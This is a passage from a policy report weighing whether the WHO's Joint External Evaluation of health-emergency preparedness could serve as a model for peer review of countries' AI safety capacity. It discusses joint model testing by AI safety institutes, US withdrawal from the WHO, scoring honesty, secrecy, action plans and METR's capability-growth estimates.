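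The visiting team could also ask about the agreement with the neighbour. If officials already use it to share information about AI incidents, even though the text doesn't mention AI, the grade from the desk review is too low. In another country, an agreement that does mention AI might not work in practice, with no one sure who may send a company's confidential data abroad. The team could go through a past incident hour by hour to see when officials first suspected AI, whom they called and how long they took to warn another government.

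Some capacities would be hard to verify even in person. For example, a test call at 3 a.m. is better evidence that a night-time contact point works than a confident answer about it. Exercises can help test such capacities. The World Internet Conference cites Polaris II, a multinational exercise that the WHO organised in April 2026, as an example for AI. The exercise tested how countries shared information, mobilised staff and coordinated across borders in a health emergency.

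### Joint testing examines models

Governments already cooperate on another kind of AI assessment, the testing of models by their AI safety institutes. According to CEPA's *Britain sets AI safety standards*, the United States, the United Kingdom, the European Union, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Canada, France, Kenya and Australia founded a network of these institutes in 2024. It is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

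In one exercise, members tested how well models follow safety rules in different languages. Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led the work with several other members, according to *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources. The automated results looked fairly similar across languages, but human experts who reviewed them found discrepancies. *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages*, from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, therefore focuses on making such tests more reliable. More recently, South Korea and Singapore jointly tested whether AI agents leak data, according to *A five step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site.

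This testing resembles peer evaluation because experts from several countries work together and compare their judgements. But they judge a model's behaviour, so the results do not show whether any of their governments has an emergency plan or a working system for incident reports. The World Internet Conference counts participation in joint tests as evidence of a country's research and international cooperation, but the models' results do not affect the country's grade.

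## Whether the model would work for AI safety

The case for copying the JEE rests on five premises: governments hold the capacities that matter, they are willing to volunteer for review and publish the results, foreign experts score them honestly, the findings lead to fixes, and an agreed standard stays valid between visits. The JEE's record offers some evidence on each premise, but nobody seems to have tested them for AI, so the choice of premises and the comparisons with AI are original analysis except where a named source supports them.

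### Governments hold the capacities that matter

In health, the IHR place their duties on states, and public agencies run disease surveillance and lead the response to most outbreaks. A team that spends a week with officials can therefore meet most of the people who would matter in an epidemic.

A few companies, most of them in the United States and China, build the most capable AI models. They know the most about what those models can do, and they can restrict or withdraw a model that runs on their own servers. Outsiders depend on them for much of the evidence. For example, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, could do this only because Anthropic gave it access to internal information. A review team visiting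 Nepal could not get such information from the country's officials.

But AI can harm a country that doesn't build it. If an AI agent attacks a hospital's computers, someone has to work out that AI was involved, warn other hospitals and decide what to disconnect. Every state needs people who can do this, and a visiting team could check whether it has them. The JEE already scores countries on their readiness for chemical accidents, which private companies often cause, without inspecting every factory.

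This makes the premise good enough for most countries, but it also narrows the review. The scores would mostly measure how well a government could cope with an AI incident, not how likely developers are to cause one. The few states with leading developers would need extra indicators, such as whether the government can demand a company's test results or order it to stop offering a model. Those indicators would probably matter more than all the others, and would apply to the governments with the most to lose from an unflattering report.

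### Governments will volunteer and publish

Almost two-thirds of states have had a JEE, so many governments will accept a review of this kind. But coverage is very uneven across regions. *Key features of sustainable capacities for risk communication in health emergencies* counted 115 countries that had completed a JEE by October 2022, and 103 of them had published a report. Forty-four of those 103 countries were in the WHO's Africa region and only two were in the Americas.

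A country can stay out of the JEE and still accept outside review. Bishowkarma, Bell and colleagues (2026) point out in *Estimating global public health security preparedness capacity* that countries in the Americas can base a voluntary external evaluation on their annual self-report. Guyana completed one in 2023.

The United States is a more worrying case because it left the WHO after taking part in the JEE. It had its second JEE in September 2024, and President Trump began the withdrawal in January 2025. According to the US health department's fact sheet *US Withdrawal from the World Health Organization*, the country formally left on 22 January 2026. It has ended its funding, recalled its staff from WHO offices and stopped taking part in technical working groups.

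The WHO has not accepted the withdrawal. When the United States joined in 1948, it reserved the right to leave on one year's notice, provided it paid its dues for the current year. It has not paid, and Just Security's *Has the U.S. Actually Withdrawn from the World Health Organization?* argues that it is therefore still legally a member. In May 2026, a committee of the World Health Assembly agreed to suspend the US vote from May 2027 if the debt is still unpaid, as Health Policy Watch's *World Health Assembly to Suspend USA’s Voting Rights, Retains Iran’s* reported. Argentina has also tried to leave, and the assembly declined to recognise its withdrawal that same week.

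The IHR are a separate agreement, and the United States technically remains a party to them, according to *The Trump presidency*, an article on global health. But in July 2025, Health Secretary Kennedy and Secretary of State Rubio announced that the country was rejecting the 2024 amendments (*United States Rejection of 2024 Amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)*, 2025). The United States thus still has its older IHR duties, including the annual self-report, but another JEE looks unlikely under this administration.

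The withdrawal also affects reviews of other countries. US experts sat on more than three-quarters of the early JEE teams. The loss of US money also forced the WHO to cut its planned base budget by 21% and lay off almost a quarter of its staff, according to Health Policy Watch. Reviews have continued, however, and the WHO's *Health Emergency Preparedness* reports that the organisation supported 20 JEEs in 2025.

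The European Union makes reviews of health preparedness compulsory. Under Regulation 2022/2371, on serious cross-border threats to health, member states must report on their preparedness every three years. The European Centre for Disease Prevention and Control also assesses each country's plans every three years. If it makes recommendations, the country has nine months to respond with an action plan. This removes the need for each country to agree to a review, but only among 27 countries that already accept common laws and institutions.

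A legal duty can also take years to have much effect. Only 60 countries sent the WHO a self-report in 2014 (Tsai and Turbat, 2020, *Is countries’ transparency associated with gaps between countries’ self and external evaluations*), compared with 195 of 196 in 2025.

The countries whose AI safety capacity matters most would be the hardest to persuade to accept a review. The United States and China each treat advanced AI as a strategic asset, and neither seems likely to let the other's experts question its officials for a week and then publish the result itself. Poorer countries would have less reason to volunteer than they do in health, where an assessment can support a request for money. More than 40 countries have used the WHO's preparedness benchmarks for planning, costing and drafting proposals in connection with the Pandemic Fund, which pays for improvements. It isn't clear who would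 pay for improvements in AI safety capacity.

Peer review could still start with a few countries, as the GHSA did with six pilots. The governments in the international network of AI safety institutes already run joint tests and could review one another first. The EU could later make such reviews compulsory for its members. The reviews would be useful to the countries involved even if the United States and China did not take part, but in that case nobody should present them as a check on the main sources of risk.

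### Foreign experts will score honestly

JEE scores have usually been lower than countries' self-reported scores, which suggests that visitors don't simply accept what their hosts tell them. Tsai and Turbat compared scores for 74 countries and found that external scores were 1 to 1.5 points below self-reported ones on a five-point scale. Bishowkarma and colleagues examined 108 cases in which a country completed both assessments in the same year and found that the self-reports were on average 13 points higher on a 100-point scale.

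The gap narrowed from 20 points in 2016–17 to six in 2022–23. Governments may have become more candid, perhaps because they knew that visiting teams would check. The two forms have also become more alike, with 28 matching indicators in the latest editions compared with 11 in the first. A less welcome possibility is that visiting teams have become more lenient.

The data can't settle this. Bishowkarma and colleagues, who all work for the WHO, acknowledge that there is no gold standard for measuring health-security capacity. They found no significant difference on 25 of the 28 indicators in 2022–23, but the comparison included only 22 JEEs, so it could easily have missed moderate differences.

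A large gap also does not prove that a government was dishonest. Tsai and Turbat expected countries with stronger civil liberties to have smaller gaps, because journalists and citizens can challenge inflated claims. Those countries had large gaps more often, but civil liberties had no clear link with the gap after the researchers accounted for human development (a measure combining income, education and life expectancy). More developed countries were about three times as likely to have a large gap. The researchers suspect that experts in those countries interpret the questions differently. Bishowkarma and colleagues offer a similar explanation: officials may count a capacity as sufficient because it exists, while external evaluators ask whether it works.

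Both studies compare self-reports with the scores that hosts and visitors agreed on, so they don't show how much the negotiation raises scores. Visitors who privately thought a country deserved a 2 might have agreed to a 3 because they heard a good argument, or because they wanted to avoid embarrassing their hosts. Bishowkarma and colleagues note that the composition of the team also matters, so another team might have reached a different score. An AI review could measure the effect of negotiation with little extra work. Each visitor would write down a score before the joint discussion, and the organisers would publish the average next to the agreed score.

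Secrecy is a bigger obstacle in AI than in most of public health. Much of the JEE's evidence is laws, plans and procedures that a health ministry can show to foreigners at little risk. An AI safety institute may hold a company's confidential test results, or details of a weakness that attackers could use. Companies might stop cooperating with an institute that shared these with a visiting team, particularly if the team included members from rival countries.

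When METR assessed Anthropic, the company had the right to redact any non-public information. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for those conclusions. Anthropic said it wanted to keep out confidential details that could help its competitors move faster. That concern is legitimate, but the redactions leave readers unable to check much of METR's reasoning.

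In the same assessment, METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether the findings depended on it, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. A report on a country could likewise mark every score that rests on confidential evidence. The visitors could also avoid many secrets by asking about procedures. They can ask who receives a dangerous test result, how quickly, and whether that person may warn another government, all without seeing the result.

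Political bias would remain, since reviewers might go easier on allies than on rivals. Mixed teams and published disagreements would help somewhat, but reviewers would still have a reason to be polite if the host country could block the report, as it can in the JEE.

### Findings lead to repairs

By September 2023, 119 countries had completed at least one JEE, and 82 had completed at least one of the national action plans that should follow it, according to *An incomplete picture* (Weets, Eaneff and Katz, 2024). But only 14 of the 82 had published a plan on the WHO's website, and only nine, none of them high-income countries, had published itemised costs.

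Even the published costs can be misleading. Some plans assign no cost to things that are obviously expensive, as Liberia's does for buying yellow fever vaccines. Weets and colleagues warn that adding up such figures will underestimate how much money countries need.

Uganda provides a rare look at what happened next. It had a JEE in 2017 and launched its plan in August 2019. *Contribution of the one health approach to strengthening health security in Uganda* reviewed 96 of the plan's activities in autumn 2020:

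| Status of the 96 activities | Share |
|---|---|
| Fully funded | 36.5% |
| Partly funded | 40.6% |
| Not funded | 22.9% |
| Fully carried out | 8.6% |
| Still in progress | 65% |

The plan was due to run until 2023 and COVID-19 had interrupted its first year, so it would be unfair to call the 8.6% a failure. It is more telling that almost a quarter of the activities had no funding more than a year after the launch and three years after the JEE.

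It is unclear whether the JEE causes improvements that would not have happened anyway. There seems to be no broad study comparing countries' first and second JEE scores, which ought to show whether they have fixed their gaps, and the stricter third edition would make such a comparison hard to interpret. Average self-reported scores have risen since reporting began, but a government's own score is weak evidence that its fixes worked.

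Part of the difficulty is that health officials host the JEE, while finance ministers and heads of government control the money. The WHO has tried to involve those leaders through the Universal Health and Preparedness Review, which it began piloting during the COVID-19 pandemic. The review is voluntary and modelled on the UN Human Rights Council's process, in which governments review one another's records. The WHO credits it with keeping preparedness on political agendas and promoting "peer learning and shared accountability", but gives no figures on money raised or gaps closed.

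Some gaps would be cheaper to fix in AI than in health. A government can name a contact point reachable at night, pass a law on incident reporting or let its AI safety institute share warnings, and none of these requires building laboratories or buying vaccines. Other gaps would be harder to fix. Skilled staff can earn far more at AI companies than in most governments, and a state with no leading developer has little power over how a foreign company trains its models.

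An AI review could therefore limit its priority actions to things the host government can do itself, each with a named official and a deadline. If a country has a channel for reporting AI incidents but no law requiring companies to use it, the reviewers could recommend such a law and find out in a short video call a year later whether parliament had passed it. This approach wouldn't guarantee action, but it would quickly show whether anyone had acted, which the published record doesn't show for most JEEs.

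### An agreed standard stays valid between visits

The IHR already required surveillance and laboratories, so the JEE did not depend on persuading governments that they needed them. The JEE could also go beyond the IHR. Tsai and Turbat note that it covered areas such as antibiotic resistance and immunisation, which the self-report of the time did not.

AI has no equivalent to the IHR. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI is a binding treaty, but it deals with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and doesn't list the capacities a country needs to handle an AI emergency. The EU's AI Act comes closer. It requires member states to appoint authorities to enforce it, and developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to report serious incidents, but only EU members have to set up these authorities. The 22 indicators in the World Internet Conference's assessment cover more of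 the relevant capacities, but researchers wrote them and no group of governments has adopted them.

Governments could agree on a voluntary standard without waiting for a treaty. It could reasonably start with reporting channels, emergency powers and contact points, since countries with very different views on AI could all find them useful. But a government that disliked its score could dismiss a voluntary standard more easily than one it had a legal duty to meet.

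Keeping the standard current would be harder. Countries are supposed to have a JEE every four to five years. METR measures AI progress by the length of the tasks that models can complete, expressed as the time a skilled person would need. Its November 2026 estimate is that this length doubles about every 3.6 months, or grows about tenfold a year (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). If the trend continued for five years, task length would grow roughly 100,000-fold. Publication delays would also matter. Nepal's JEE report came out almost six months after the visit, and at METR's estimated rate, task length would roughly triple in that time. These comparisons with the JEE are this report's own calculations, not forecasts by METR.

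METR's tasks mostly involve software, and their length doesn't measure danger. A country's readiness also doesn't decay at the rate models improve. A contact point that answers the phone at 3 a.m. and a legal duty to report incidents both remain useful when models become ten times as capable. But a list of the attacks AI agents can carry out could be obsolete within months, as could a method for testing models or an estimate of how many incidents a response team must handle at once.

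Under a standard for AI, visitors could assess laws, powers and contact points every few years, while experts updated the technical questions at least once a year. Sierra Leone already holds a similar yearly review between its JEEs. Officials from several sectors meet for two or three days to complete the compulsory self-report and score the country with the full JEE tool, as *Improving global health security through implementation of the National Action Plan* describes. Each group must give evidence for its scores. For AI, foreign experts could check the yearly results remotely and visit early if a serious incident or a large jump in capability made the last review unreliable.

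Frequent updates would make scores harder to compare over time, a problem the JEE already has with only three editions. But nine indicators, including early warning surveillance, laboratory testing and legal instruments, kept consistent definitions across all the editions that Bishowkarma and colleagues compared. An AI review could keep a similarly small set of questions fixed to track progress and update the rest as the technology changes.
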